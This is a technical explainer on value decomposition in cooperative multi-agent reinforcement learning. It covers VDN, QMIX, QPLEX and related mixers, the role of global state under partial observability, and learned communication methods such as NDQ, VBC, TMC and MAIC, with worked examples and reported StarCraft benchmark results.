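Across nine SMACv2 scenarios with five runs each, the correction raised VDN from uncompetitive to about QPLEX's level or slightly above, with more stable training. In Overcooked, a game where two agents prepare meals together, the version that extends QMIX did best. So more flexible mixers may still benefit from a good starting form, even when they can all represent the same functions in principle.

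These corrections don't show which agents' actions depend on each other. One could add a separate term for every subset of agents, but twenty agents have more than a million subsets. In *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead feed weighted sums of utilities into continued fractions (fractions nested inside the denominators of other fractions). Expanding these produces products of several agents' utilities, and the coefficients estimate how strongly those agents interact. A depth of $d$ captures interactions among up to $d$ agents, with complexity that grows linearly with the size of the team.

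### What richer mixers leave unsolved

A mixer that can represent the right values may still fail to learn them. Ye, Li and colleagues prove this in *Towards Global Optimality in Cooperative MARL with the Transformation And Distillation Framework* (2022). For any value decomposition method that can represent all IGM functions and trains by gradient descent, there are tasks and starting weights from which it converges to a suboptimal policy.

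The three-action game with payoffs of 8, −12 and 0 shows how this can happen. Suppose both agents currently prefer B. IGM then requires (B, B) to have the highest total, so the best fit gives 4 to both (A, A) and (B, B), for a squared error of 32. A fit with (A, A) highest would have no error. But if agent 1 switches to A first, IGM requires (A, B) to have the highest total, although its payoff is −12, and the smallest possible error rises to about 205. If both agents switch together, they pass through a point where each is indifferent between A and B. The four combinations of A and B must then share one value although their payoffs differ, which makes the error even larger. Gradient descent moves in small steps that reduce the error, so it tends to stay at (B, B).

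This does not happen from every starting point. Wang and colleagues trained QPLEX on uniform data in the harder three-action game, and it found the best joint action. But it failed on the eight-agent predator-prey task that Weighted QMIX solved, even though QPLEX's mixer can represent the values there.

Ye and colleagues avoid the problem by first training a controller that, like AlphaStar, chooses the agents' actions one after another. This turns the task into a single-agent problem, for which some algorithms are guaranteed to find the best policy. They then train separate policies to imitate the controller. The guarantee applies to these policies only if every agent sees the full state, since an agent can't reproduce a choice that depended on information it lacks.

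Partial observation also limits what any method based on IGM can represent. Suppose only robot 1 can see whether a light is red or green, and robot 2 has to press the button of the same colour. Given both robots' histories, the best button depends on the light, but robot 2's utilities depend only on its own history, so they must favour the same button whatever the light's colour. No positive weighting or correction term can change this. Robot 2 needs either a message from robot 1 or an observation that reveals the colour.

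## What is lost when training has no global state?

The robot that cannot see the light's colour lacks that information when it acts, and no change to its training can supply it. A missing global state also causes problems during training. Conditions that no agent sees can add noise to the rewards, and the team's value may depend on a combination of observations that a sum of the agents' individual values can't express.

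### Missing information when acting

A simplified version of the light example shows how large this loss can be. Agent 1 sees a signal, left or right with equal probability, and the team earns 1 point if agent 2 plays the same direction. Agent 2 sees nothing, and agent 1's own action has no effect. If agent 2 plays left with probability $p$, the team's average score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

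The score is 0.5 for every policy, however the agents were trained. With a message from agent 1, it could be 1.

*Rethinking Individual Global Max in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the general problem. Several global states can produce the same observation $o_i$, so an action's value under that observation is a weighted average of its values in those states:

$$Q_i(o_i, a_i) = \sum_s P(s \mid o_i)\, Q(s, a_i).$$

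In the signal game, this average is 0.5 for both of agent 2's actions. The paper also tests the effect in StarCraft, where agents with a sight range of 0 imitated agents trained with a sight range of 9. The imitators' value estimates had errors that led to wrong actions, because the original strategy relied on things the imitators could not see.

A sight range of 0 is extreme, and a moderate reduction may hurt performance very little. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GlobeDiff*, cut the range from 9 to 3 in SMACv2, and the win rate of MAPPO, a standard method that trains the agents' policies directly, fell by only 0.03. They conclude that the local observations in this benchmark still contain enough information, which makes it a poor test of partial observability.

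Memory can also make up for some missing information. Rashid and colleagues removed the recurrent layer from QMIX's agents on two SMAC maps. Removing it made no difference on 3s5z, where each side has three Stalkers (ranged units) and five Zealots (melee units). But on a map where three Stalkers have to keep retreating from five Zealots while shooting at them, the agents needed memory to learn the manoeuvre. Memory would not help in the signal game, because agent 2 never sees anything related to the signal.

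### Noise from conditions that no agent sees

Suppose one of an agent's two actions earns 1 point more than the other. A hidden part of the state also adds 10 points to the reward half the time, whatever the agent does. In the warehouse, this could be a bonus for deliveries made while a lorry is waiting outside, where no camera can see it.

The bonus has a standard deviation of 5. If the agent tries each action $N$ times, the standard error of the difference between the two average rewards is

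$$\sqrt{\frac{25}{N} + \frac{25}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{50}{N}}.$$

It takes 200 samples of each action to bring this down to 0.5, half the true difference. With ten samples of each, the worse action looks at least as good as the better one about 41% of the time, compared with less than 3% of the time with 200.

A Q-learner with a fixed learning rate gives recent samples more weight than older ones, so its estimates never settle completely. For a tabular learner with $\alpha = 0.1$, each estimate keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 1.15, which is larger than the difference the agent is trying to detect.

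A state-dependent baseline removes this noise. The learner computes

$$Q_{tot} = \sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i) + b(s),$$

where a small network supplies $b(s)$. This network can learn from every sample, whichever action the agent took, that the bonus adds 10 in some states and 0 in others. Once it has done so, the utilities only have to account for the remaining 0 or 1 point, and one sample of each action is enough to tell them apart. VDN would eventually rank the actions correctly without the baseline, so what it loses here is time and data.

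VDN already removes some noise of this kind. If another robot could see the lorry, that robot's utilities could all rise by 10 while the lorry was there and so act as a baseline for its teammates. The sum can absorb a condition only if at least one agent sees it.

Knowing the state does not remove every kind of randomness, and it can move noise to an earlier step. Suppose chance determines between steps 1 and 2 whether the team will receive a 10-point bonus at step 2, with even odds. Ignoring discounting, VDN values step 2 at 6 points in every case (5 for the average bonus and 1 for the better action), so its target for step 1 is steady. A learner with a state-dependent baseline values step 2 at either 1 or 11, so its target for step 1 varies. The state is more clearly useful for conditions fixed from the start of an episode.

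### Values that depend on combined observations

Suppose each of two agents sees a private bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the value of their situation is 1 only if the bits differ:

| | Agent 2 sees 0 | Agent 2 sees 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 sees 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 1 sees 1 | 1 | 0 |

In this example, two agents each see one bit, and the value is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. A sum of one term per agent can't represent these values, because it must give the two matching cases the same total as the two differing cases, and those totals are 0 and 2. Whichever bit an agent sees, the average value is 0.5, so the best additive fit is 0.5 everywhere, which is wrong by 0.5 in every case. A baseline $b(s)$ can correct this by adding 0.5 when the bits differ and subtracting 0.5 when they match.

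The error can matter when earlier actions determine the bits. Suppose two robots each choose one of two aisles, and on the next step they deliver a parcel only if they chose different ones. Each robot remembers only its own choice, which is now its private bit. If they have chosen at random so far, VDN values the next step at 0.5 for all four combinations, so its targets don't favor any of them. A mixer that receives both positions produces a target of 1 when the aisles differ and 0 when they match. Learning which aisles to choose still requires a mixer like QMIX's, as in the earlier example of two robots passing each other.

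The trainer does not need a global state to solve this problem. It already collects both bits, and VDN simply has no parameters that could combine them. The following table shows where extra input to the mixer can help:

| Problem | Mixer receives the state | Mixer receives all agents' histories |
|---|---|---|
| An agent lacks information when it acts | No | No |
| Hidden conditions add noise to the rewards | Yes | Only if some agent has seen signs of them |
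| The value depends on combined observations | Yes, if the state contains them | Yes |

### Evidence that the state helps

Rashid and colleagues tried to find out why QMIX outperforms VDN by testing versions with different uses of the state. They chose three SMAC maps on which QMIX had a large lead:

| Map | Difficulty | VDN's median win rate | QMIX's median win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3s5z | Easy | 84% | 97% |
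| 2c_vs_64zg (two Colossi against 64 Zerglings) | Hard | 21% | 58% |
| MMM2 | Super hard | 1% | 69% |

VDN-S adds a state-dependent baseline to VDN's sum. Its learning curves were above VDN's but below QMIX's, so the state accounts for part of QMIX's lead over VDN. QMIX-NS learns a mixer whose weights are the same in every state, but it keeps a state-dependent baseline, even though its name suggests "no state". It did better than VDN-S on the two harder maps but very poorly on 3s5z. Rashid and colleagues call the poor result surprising because QMIX-NS can represent everything VDN-S can.

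The state therefore seems to be useful for setting the weights as well as the baseline. Suppose the mixer is a weighted sum,

$$Q_{tot} = \sum_i w_i(s)\, Q_i(h_i, a_i) + b(s), \qquad w_i(s) \ge 0.$$

Agent $i$'s update then becomes

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \alpha\, \delta\, w_i(s)\, \nabla_{\theta_i} Q_i(h_i, a_i).$$

VDN always gives every unit a weight of 1. The mixer can instead give a large weight to a unit in the middle of the fighting and a small one to a unit far away, so most of the correction goes to the unit whose action mattered.

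A mixer of this form with a single linear layer matched QMIX on 3s5z but performed worse on the other two maps. Rashid and colleagues then added a second linear layer. The extra layer does not let the mixer represent any new functions, but it made training faster and recovered most of QMIX's performance. Most of QMIX's advantage on these maps therefore seems to come from a state-dependent weighted sum that is easy to train. The non-linear part of the mixer helped slightly on 2c_vs_64zg.

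QMIX also has more parameters than VDN during training, so Rashid and colleagues enlarged VDN's agent networks to check whether this explained the difference. An extra layer improved VDN's results on MMM2 considerably, but it still did not match QMIX. Enlarging the baseline network in VDN-S made little difference.

The researchers selected these maps because QMIX had a large lead on them, so they are not a typical sample. A baseline also doesn't help when the effects of agents' actions depend on each other. In the two-step game with payoffs of 7 and 8, where every agent already sees the state, VDN and VDN-S both earned 7, while QMIX-NS earned 8.

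The original conference paper, *QMIX* (2018), tested a mixer that received no state, with 20 runs per method. On two maps that mix Stalkers and Zealots, this mixer performed about as well as VDN or slightly better, so a more flexible mixer gained little without the state. The state also helped little without a more flexible mixer. VDN-S had the state but never learned to protect its Stalkers from the enemy's Zealots, whereas QMIX learned to block those Zealots with its own while its Stalkers fired from a distance. These experiments used a weaker opponent than later experiments did, so the win rates are not directly comparable.

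Extra state information does not always help. When Rashid and colleagues added the state to a redesigned version of COMA's central value network, performance fell on a map with two Stalkers and three Zealots on each side.

### Can the state mislead the agents?

Giving the mixer the state may create a conflict. In the signal game, the best action given the state is always the direction of the signal. A value function that takes the state as input could assign the highest value to left in one state and to right in the other, even though agent 2 can't tell the two states apart.

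Marchesini, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Stateful Value Factorization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the theory behind QMIX and QPLEX did not address this. It describes joint values $Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$ that depend on histories, while the usual implementations train values $Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, s, \mathbf{a})$ that also depend on the state. Since the agents do not know the state, IGM should apply to the average over the states that are possible given their histories:

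$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} \mathbb{E}_{s \mid \mathbf{h}}\big[Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, s, \mathbf{a})\big] = \Big(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1, a_1),\ \dots,\ \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(h_n, a_n)\Big).$$

QMIX provably meets this condition. Its mixer satisfies ordinary IGM in every state, so the agents' separate best actions form a joint action that is best in every state, and therefore also best on average, whatever the probabilities of the states.

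The state can change the value of a joint action, but not which joint action has the highest value. The same argument applies to QPLEX. Marchesini and colleagues conclude that using the state does not itself bias either method. Their proof does not apply to Weighted QMIX, whose own analysis assumes that every agent sees the full state.

The values themselves can still be wrong, as the signal game shows. Suppose agent 2 has played at random and its utility is slightly higher for left. When the signal is left, a QMIX mixer that receives the state can fit the rewards of 1 and 0 exactly. When the signal is right, the mixer can't rank right above left, as the correct values do, so its best fit is 0.5 for both actions. Its average value for left is therefore (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, whereas VDN's sum gives the true value, 0.5. A team offered a choice between this game and a certain 0.6 points would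 wrongly choose the game if it used the mixer's values.

This error shrinks as agent 2 explores less. If agent 2 explores with probability $\epsilon$, the estimate is $0.5 + \epsilon/4$, or 0.525 for $\epsilon = 0.1$. The error does not contradict the proof, which is about the choice of actions. Marchesini and colleagues state that the methods may have other biases, because restricting the mixer also introduces bias.

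Using the state instead of histories also reduces what QPLEX can represent. The state can be the same even when the agents remember different things. For example, robot 2 may or may not have noticed a parcel it passed earlier. A mixer that receives only the state has to use the same weights in both cases. The proof that QPLEX can represent every value function satisfying IGM relies on weights that depend on the joint history, so it does not apply to the usual implementation.

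*Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* finds the same difference for QFIX. Its correction can produce every joint value that satisfies IGM if it receives the joint history, with or without the state. The proof does not cover a correction that receives only the state, but the SMACv2 experiments used the state alone to allow a fair comparison with QPLEX. QFIX improved greatly on VDN in those experiments, but because it had the global state during training, the improvement may not carry over to a team that trains without one.

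### Replacing the state with zeros or noise

Marchesini and colleagues also tested how much the state contributes by replacing it with either a vector of zeros or random numbers between 0 and 1. With zeros, the mixer's networks can only learn weights and biases that are the same in every state. The test left out VDN because its mixer does not take the state as input.

Each method ran ten times in SMACLite, a faster version of SMAC that needs less computing power. Scores range from 0 to 20, and 20 means the team defeated all its enemies. With the settings from the main experiments, QMIX scored 3.6 to 7.8 points higher with the state than without it on all three maps. QPLEX scored 2.2 to 3.8 points higher with the state on two of the maps. On the third, 5s10z, where each side has five Stalkers and ten Zealots, QPLEX did equally well when noise replaced the state and slightly better when zeros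 did.

The researchers then tuned the versions without a state separately and reported the results for 5s10z:

| Mixer's input | QMIX | QPLEX |
|---|---|---|
| State | 15.8 ± 0.4 | 16.2 ± 2.1 |
| Random noise | 14.5 ± 1.4 | 18.0 ± 0.6 |
| Zeros | 14.7 ± 0.1 | 18.3 ± 0.8 |

Tuning raised QMIX's score with zeros in place of the state from 8.0 to 14.7. Most of its original deficit on this map therefore came from unsuitable settings rather than the missing information. This is a reason for caution about other ablations that remove the state and change nothing else, because their settings may suit only the original method.

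The results do not show that the state is generally unnecessary. QMIX still did slightly better with it, and although QPLEX gained 2.1 points when zeros replaced the state, that gain is no larger than the spread of its scores with the state. The tuned comparison covers only one map, and the state had helped both methods on the other two before tuning. The experiment with shorter sight ranges suggests that StarCraft agents see much of what they need, so the benchmark may contain few hidden conditions that a baseline could account for.

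Marchesini and colleagues also used a task in which the agents see far less. Two agents work on a 30-by-30 grid, and each sees only the square in front of it. The team earns 100 points for moving a large box to the goal, which takes both agents, and 10 for moving a small one. The team loses 10 points if one agent pushes the large box alone.

Existing methods whose mixers received the state did poorly here. Their agents wandered until one happened to push a small box to the goal. DuelMIX, the researchers' own method, uses separate network outputs for each agent's general situation and for its individual actions. Its agents went straight to the small boxes, but they did not learn to move the large one either. Giving the mixer the state does not tell an agent where its partner is. The penalty for pushing alone probably contributed too, since it discourages an agent from trying the large box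 when its partner rarely helps.

### Giving the mixer the agents' histories

When the trainer has no global state, the most direct substitute is the agents' joint history, which it already collects. A mixer that receives this history can value combinations of observations correctly and account for a hidden condition once any agent has seen signs of it.

The main drawback is that the mixer needs a larger input. In Sunehag and colleagues' grid worlds, each agent sees 75 numbers per step, so a mixer for five such agents would receive 375 and would also have to summarise them over time. The agents' recurrent networks already produce summaries that the mixer could use. In Rashid and colleagues' implementation of QTRAN, a shared network processes each agent's 64-number memory together with its action, and the learner adds up the results, so the size of the combined input does not grow with the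 team. Their implementation also feeds in the global state, but a trainer without one could leave it out.

More information does not guarantee better results. In one comparison, Yang and colleagues gave every agent's policy the current observations of the whole team, and on some maps these agents did worse than agents that saw only their own observations. The extra input went to the policies, not to a mixer, but a mixer may have similar trouble learning which parts of a large input are useful.

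### Inferring the state from observations

Another approach is to estimate the global state. *SIDE* (2021) does this for value decomposition, and GlobeDiff, a recent method from Yang and colleagues, does it for agents that need the state while they act.

The global state is hard to infer because many states can fit the same observations. Suppose a robot's observations show that a parcel is in either aisle 1 or aisle 3. A network that minimises its average squared error would place the parcel in aisle 2, where it cannot be. GlobeDiff instead uses a diffusion model, the kind behind many image generators, to produce one plausible state at a time.

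During training, the method adds random noise $\epsilon$ to a true state $s$ in $K$ stages. After stage $k$, the corrupted state is

$$s^k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha^k}\; s + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha^k}\;\epsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha^k$ falls as $k$ increases, so less of the true state remains. A network learns to predict the noise from the corrupted state, the available observations $x$ and a short code $z$. The code identifies which of the possible states is the right one. One network computes it from the observations and the true state during training, and a second learns to produce suitable codes from the observations alone. When the agents act, the method starts from pure noise and removes a little at each stage, five stages by default, until it has a complete state.

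GlobeDiff therefore still needs a simulator that reveals the state during training. Its diffusion model trains on true states, first from an existing dataset and then from new episodes, and the agents' policies also train on true states. GlobeDiff helps after training, when the agents no longer receive the state but can act on an estimate of it.

Yang and colleagues tested GlobeDiff with MAPPO, so they did not measure its effect on VDN or QMIX. To make the tasks harder, they removed the enemies' types and health from the agents' observations. The agents worked either from their own last few observations or from the whole team's current ones. Average win rates over three runs included the following:

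| Map | Observations used to infer the state | MAPPO | MAPPO with GlobeDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6h_vs_8z | The agent's own | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| MMM2 | The agent's own | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | The agent's own | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Protoss, 5 against 5 | The whole team's | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Zerg, 5 against 5 | The whole team's | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Zerg, 10 against 11 | The whole team's | 0.06 | 0.12 |

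Simpler networks used in place of the diffusion model did not significantly improve results on most maps. Yang and colleagues also enlarged MAPPO's networks to about the same total size as GlobeDiff, but this did not produce similar gains. That check is weak because the larger version probably trained badly. It won only 1% of its battles on each of the first three maps in the table, far fewer than the ordinary version.

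On those three maps, GlobeDiff's agents had no source of information beyond their own observations while acting. The gains must come from making better use of those observations, with the help of what the model learned about typical states during training. Inference cannot supply information that the observations do not contain. Yang and colleagues' bound on the error of an inferred state $\hat{s}$ includes a term for this:

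$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\hat{s} - s\|^2\big] \le 2\,W_2^2 + 4\,\mathrm{Var}(s \mid x).$$

$W_2$ measures how far the model's distribution of possible states is from the true one, and training can reduce this distance. The variance of the true state given the observations remains even if the model is perfect. In the signal game, agent 2 could infer a plausible signal every time and still be wrong half the time, so the team would still score 0.5. On the maps where GlobeDiff uses the whole team's observations, the agents partly avoid this limit by sharing what they see at every step.

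## How is VDN used in agents that communicate?

When agents can exchange messages as they act, they can pass on observations that no mixer could supply. The messages change what each agent's utility can depend on, and the sum turns the team reward into a training signal for utilities and messages alike. The team value becomes

$$Q_{tot} = \sum_i Q_i(h_i, m_i, a_i),$$

where $m_i$ stands for the messages that agent $i$ has received. A network called an encoder computes each message from the sender's own history.

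The messages are fixed by the time the agents choose their actions, so each agent's action still appears in only one term of VDN's sum. IGM therefore holds, and each agent can pick its own best action given the messages it has received.

In the signal-matching game, every team that doesn't communicate scores 0.5, but a one-bit message is enough to raise the score to 1. Agent 1 sends 0 for left and 1 for right. Agent 2's utility can then be 1 for the matching direction and 0 for the other, while agent 1's utilities stay at 0, so the two agents' utilities always sum to the reward.

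*Learning Nearly Decomposable Value Functions via Communication Minimization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives a less artificial example with three sensors in a row. Two neighbouring sensors have to scan an area together to find a target there. A target worth 20 points is always present in area 1, between sensors 1 and 2. A target worth 30 points appears half the time in area 2, between sensors 2 and 3. Each scan subtracts 5 points, and sensor 1 cannot see area 2.

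Without messages, sensor 1's best policy is to scan every time. The team then earns 30 − 15 = 15 points when the second target is present and 20 − 10 = 10 when it is absent, or 12.5 on average. QMIX converged to this score even though its mixer received the global state. If sensor 3 messages sensor 1 whenever the second target appears, sensor 1 can skip its scan in those cases, and the average rises to 15. The researchers' own method, NDQ (nearly decomposable Q-functions), learned to send this message.

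### How the team reward trains the messages

The sender receives no reward for a useful message. Its encoder learns from the team's TD error, which reaches it through the receivers' utilities. If agent $j$ sends message $m_{ji}$ to agent $i$, and $\theta_c$ stands for the encoder's weights, the update is

$$\theta_c \leftarrow \theta_c + \alpha\,\delta \sum_{i \ne j} \frac{\partial Q_i}{\partial m_{ji}}\,\nabla_{\theta_c} m_{ji}.$$

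The first fraction measures how much the receiver's utility for the action it took changes when the message changes. The last factor measures how much the message changes when the encoder's weights change. Because VDN sums the utilities, it contributes a factor of 1, so every receiver's utility counts equally. Sunehag and colleagues' channels passed gradients between players in the same way.

This calculation requires real-valued messages, because a message restricted to 0 or 1 has no slope. The trainer also has to recompute each message from the sender's stored history, because a message stored in the buffer would be a constant.

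In the signal game, both agents learn at once. Let $x$ be 1 when the signal is left and −1 when it is right, and let agent 1 send $m = wx$. Agent 2's utility is $0.5 + vm$ for left and $0.5 - vm$ for right. These utilities are correct when $vw = 0.5$. Suppose $w = 0.5$, $v = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ at the start. If the signal is left and agent 2 plays left, the total is 0.6, the reward is 1 and the TD error is 0.4.

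- The sender's weight $w$ rises by 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.008.
- The receiver's weight $v$ rises by 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.02.

The total for the same situation is now about 0.612. Each agent's step is proportional to the other's weight. If $v$ were 0, the sender's weight would not change, so the sender cannot learn from a receiver that ignores its messages. Most of the methods below therefore add losses that train the messages more directly.

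### Adding messages or feeding them in

One way to use a message is to feed it into the receiver's utility network along with the receiver's history. NDQ does this, as does MASIA, introduced in *Efficient Communication via Self-supervised Information Aggregation* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2023). MASIA first combines all agents' observations into one summary using attention, which learns how much weight to give each input. A second network then lets each agent pick out the parts of the summary that matter to it.

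Three other methods use messages that contain one number for each of the receiver's actions. The receiver simply adds them to its own utilities:

$$Q_i(h_i, m_i, a_i) = Q_i^{loc}(h_i, a_i) + \sum_{j \ne i} m_{ji}(a_i)$$

Three communication methods can be used with VDN. *Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Variance Based Control* (Zhang, Zhang and Lin, 2019) introduces variance-based control (VBC). *Succinct and Robust Multi-Agent Communication With Temporal Message Control* (Zhang, Lin and Zhang, 2020) introduces temporal message control (TMC). *Multi-Agent Incentive Communication via Decentralized Teammate Modeling* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces multi-agent incentive communication (MAIC). In these methods, messages are added to the receiving agent's action values. If a robot values waiting at 1.0 and lifting at 0.8, a message that adds 0 to waiting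 and 0.5 to lifting raises the value of lifting to 1.3, so the robot lifts.

An agent that adds incoming messages to its own action values can't represent some rules that depend on both the message and its own observation. Suppose two robots each see a private bit, and robot 2 should go left if the bits match and right if they differ. Robot 2's preference for left would be a number for its own bit plus a number for the message. As in the earlier example of two private bits, such a sum can't separate matching bits from differing ones, unless robot 1 can also see robot 2's bit. Robot 2 can represent the rule if its network takes the message as an input instead.

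Yuan and colleagues argue that added messages are easier to learn from, because a longer input gives the receiver's network more situations to tell apart. They also found them easier to do without. On the StarCraft map MMM2, they trained four methods and then dropped 90% of the messages, mostly by cutting those with the smallest values:

| Method | How messages enter | Win rate with all messages | Win rate with 90% cut |
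|---|---|---|---|
| MAIC | Added | 96.7% | 96.5% |
| TMC | Added | 85.6% | 78.7% |
| VBC | Added | 59.8% | 57.8% |
| NDQ | Fed in | 72.5% | 7.5% |

When a small message is added to the utilities, cutting it changes them only slightly, whereas removing an input to a network can change its output unpredictably. On six other StarCraft maps, however, Wang and colleagues cut 80% of NDQ's messages without much loss, so its collapse on MMM2 may depend on the map or the settings.

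### When agents send, and what shapes the messages

The methods also differ in when agents send and in the losses they add to the TD loss.

| Method | When an agent sends | Added losses | Mixers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| VBC | When an undecided teammate asks and the message could change its choice | Penalty on variance within a message | Sum, QMIX |
| TMC | When the message has changed enough, or after a time limit | Penalty on change over time; reward for decisive utilities | Sum, QMIX |
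| MAIC | To teammates that receive enough weight | Teammate model; penalty on evenly spread weights | Sum, QMIX, QPLEX |
| NDQ | When parts of the message are far enough from zero | Link to the receiver's action; pull towards zero | QMIX |
| MASIA | At every step | State reconstruction; prediction of future summaries | Sum, QMIX, QPLEX |

In VBC, an agent first looks at its own utilities. If they are 0.1, 1.6 and 3.8, the best action leads by 2.2. With a threshold of 1.0, the agent acts without asking anyone. If the lead is below the threshold, it broadcasts a request, and a teammate replies only if the numbers in its message vary enough. A message of (2, 2, 2) has zero variance and would raise all three actions equally, so it could not change the choice. The training loss is

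$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - Q_{tot})^2\big] + \lambda \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(m_i),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $m_i$ here is the message that agent $i$ sends. The penalty keeps messages close to uniform unless the difference improves the team's value estimate.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that VBC's values end up within a fixed distance of the optimal ones, and that this distance is proportional to $\lambda$ and the number of agents. The proof assumes a table with a separately updated entry for every joint action, so it does not cover a total computed by adding the agents' utilities. Values learned with such a total can diverge.

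TMC relies on an agent's successive messages being similar, so the first added loss penalises differences between its recent messages. An agent sends a new message only if it differs enough from the last one it sent, or if a set number of steps has passed. Receivers reuse the last message until it expires, which also helps them cope when a message is lost.

Reusing an old message can lead to a mistake when two actions are nearly tied. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the old message is (2.3, 2.8, 0.2) and the new one, which the sender does not send, is (2.4, 2.7, 0.2). A receiver whose own utilities are (0.5, 0.1, 0.1) gets totals of 2.8 and 2.9 for the first two actions from the old message, but 2.9 and 2.8 from the new one, so it picks the second action when it should pick the first. TMC's other added loss therefore rewards a large gap between an agent's two best actions. In VDN, that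 gap estimates how much the team would lose by the second-best choice, so widening it makes agents more decisive but their value estimates less accurate.

VBC and TMC broadcast the same vector to everyone, so a message can't raise the value of "left" for one teammate and "right" for another. MAIC computes a separate message for each teammate. The sender builds a short code $z_{ij}$ for teammate $j$ from its own history and $j$'s identity label, and uses the code to produce a vector of action values and a weight. The sender's weights add up to 1, and it drops the link to any teammate whose weight falls below $\rho/n$, where the designer sets $\rho$ between 0 and 1. In one foraging game with four agents, agent 4 gave its teammates weights of 0.11, 0.69 and 0.20. With $\rho$ at 0.5, the threshold would be 0.125, and agent 4 would send to only two of them.

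MAIC's loss for the teammate model is meant to make the code informative about the teammate's next action. It rests on a lower bound for the information that the code carries about that action:

$$I(z_{ij};\, a_j \mid h_i) \ge -\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\big]$$

$D_{KL}$ measures how much two distributions differ. $p$ is the distribution of the code given the sender's history, and $q$ is a learned approximation that also conditions on the teammate's action. Because $D_{KL}$ is never negative, the right side is at most zero, and the information on the left is always at least that. The bound therefore holds even for a useless code, and the loss can reach its minimum if $q$ ignores the action. An ablation without teammate modelling performed only about as well as QMIX, but it also replaced the tailored messages with broadcasts, so the benefit may come from tailoring the messages rather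 than from this loss.

NDQ's corresponding loss does not have this problem. NDQ trains a separate network to predict the receiver's action from the receiver's history and messages, and the loss penalises poor predictions. A second loss pulls messages towards zero unless they help. On the sensor task, a moderate pull left only the one necessary message. When the pull was a hundred times weaker than this, sensor 2 also sent sensor 1 the same information, and when it was a thousand times stronger than the moderate pull, all messages disappeared.

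### How well the sum works with messages

VBC provides the most direct comparison of mixers. Zhang and colleagues trained it with VDN's sum and with QMIX's mixer on six StarCraft maps, 15 times each, against the game's medium-strength AI. They also trained a version with VDN's sum in which every agent always received every message.

On all six maps, every communicating team won more often than VDN and QMIX did without messages. The version with full communication beat QMIX even though it lacked QMIX's flexible mixer and global state. On these maps, receiving information during the battle helped more than having state information during training. Part of the advantage could come from the extra parameters in the message encoders, which the experiment did not control for.

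The choice of mixer hardly affected how much the agents communicated. With VDN's sum, the share of agent pairs that communicated at each step ranged from 4.3% on the easiest maps to 35.9% on a map with six Hydralisks against eight Zealots. With QMIX's mixer, the shares were at most 1.2 percentage points higher. On the Hydralisk map, the agents communicated mainly at the beginning, while they lined up along the edge of the map so that the enemy could not surround them.

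Zhang and colleagues also tested the sum on a navigation task in which six agents have to reach their destinations without colliding:

| Method | Average distance from destination | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| VDN without messages | 3.886 | 1.872 |
| Sum with full communication | 2.990 | 0.161 |
| VBC with the sum | 2.687 | 0.169 |

Full communication reduced collisions by more than 90%. VBC reduced them about as much and got the agents closer to their destinations, although only 8.8% of agent pairs communicated at each step. Most of this communication was between nearby agents.

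Yuan and colleagues combined MAIC with VDN, QMIX and QPLEX on two StarCraft maps, and each combination outperformed the same mixer without messages. On two smaller tasks, they combined MAIC only with VDN. In the first, level-based foraging, four agents with different skill levels collect food on a ten-by-ten grid and see only two squares in each direction. Agents can pick up an item only if the levels of those trying add up to at least the item's level. MAIC came close to the maximum return after 800,000 steps, sooner than QMIX, NDQ and TMC.

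The second task, Hallway, tests timing. Three agents start at random points in corridors of 2, 6 and 10 squares. Each sees only its own position, and the team wins only if all three reach the goal at the same time. MAIC solved the task, while QMIX, TMC and NDQ mostly failed. The results on these two tasks show that a simple sum can support precise coordination when messages carry the right information. MAIC used only the sum on both tasks, so we can't tell whether another mixer would do better.

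### What messages leave unsolved

Agents that tell each other what they observe may still not know which of several good joint actions to take. The two robots that meet in an aisle, and earn 1 point for keeping to the same side, can report everything they observe about the aisle and still have no reason to prefer either side, because neither can observe which way the other is about to move.

A message about intentions can help two robots that must keep to the same side to avoid colliding. If robot 1 sends its preferred side but explores by picking a side at random 10% of the time, it keeps to the side it sent with probability 0.95. Robot 2's average reward is then 0.95 for choosing the same side and 0.05 for choosing the other. Only one robot should adjust to the other's message, though. If robot 1 intends to keep left and robot 2 right, and each follows the other's message, they swap sides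 and still collide.

The added messages in VBC, TMC and MAIC can coordinate the robots' choices. Robot 1's history determines both its own preference and its message, so training can make robot 1 favour left and send a message that raises the value of left for robot 2.

Agents that have time to wait can manage with reports alone. In a two-agent version of Hallway, NDQ's agents learned to stop one square before the goal. The first to arrive sent a signal repeatedly until the other signalled back, and then they moved together. They won every game even with 80% of their messages cut, whereas QMIX's agents lost about half their games.

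Sending intended actions does not help when the sender prefers the wrong action. In the three-action game with payoffs of 8, −12 and 0, two agents that have settled on B would send each other "B" every time. The messages would add no new information, and both agents would keep avoiding A.

They could escape if agent 1 announced its actual action, including random ones, before agent 2 chose. Agent 2 would learn that A is worth 8 after an announcement of A. But agent 1's action would now affect both its own utility and, through the message, agent 2's, so the maximum of the sum would no longer equal the sum of the separate maxima. For instance, if agent 1's utilities were all 0 and agent 2's equalled the payoffs, the sum would match the payoffs exactly, but agent 1 would have no reason to prefer A.

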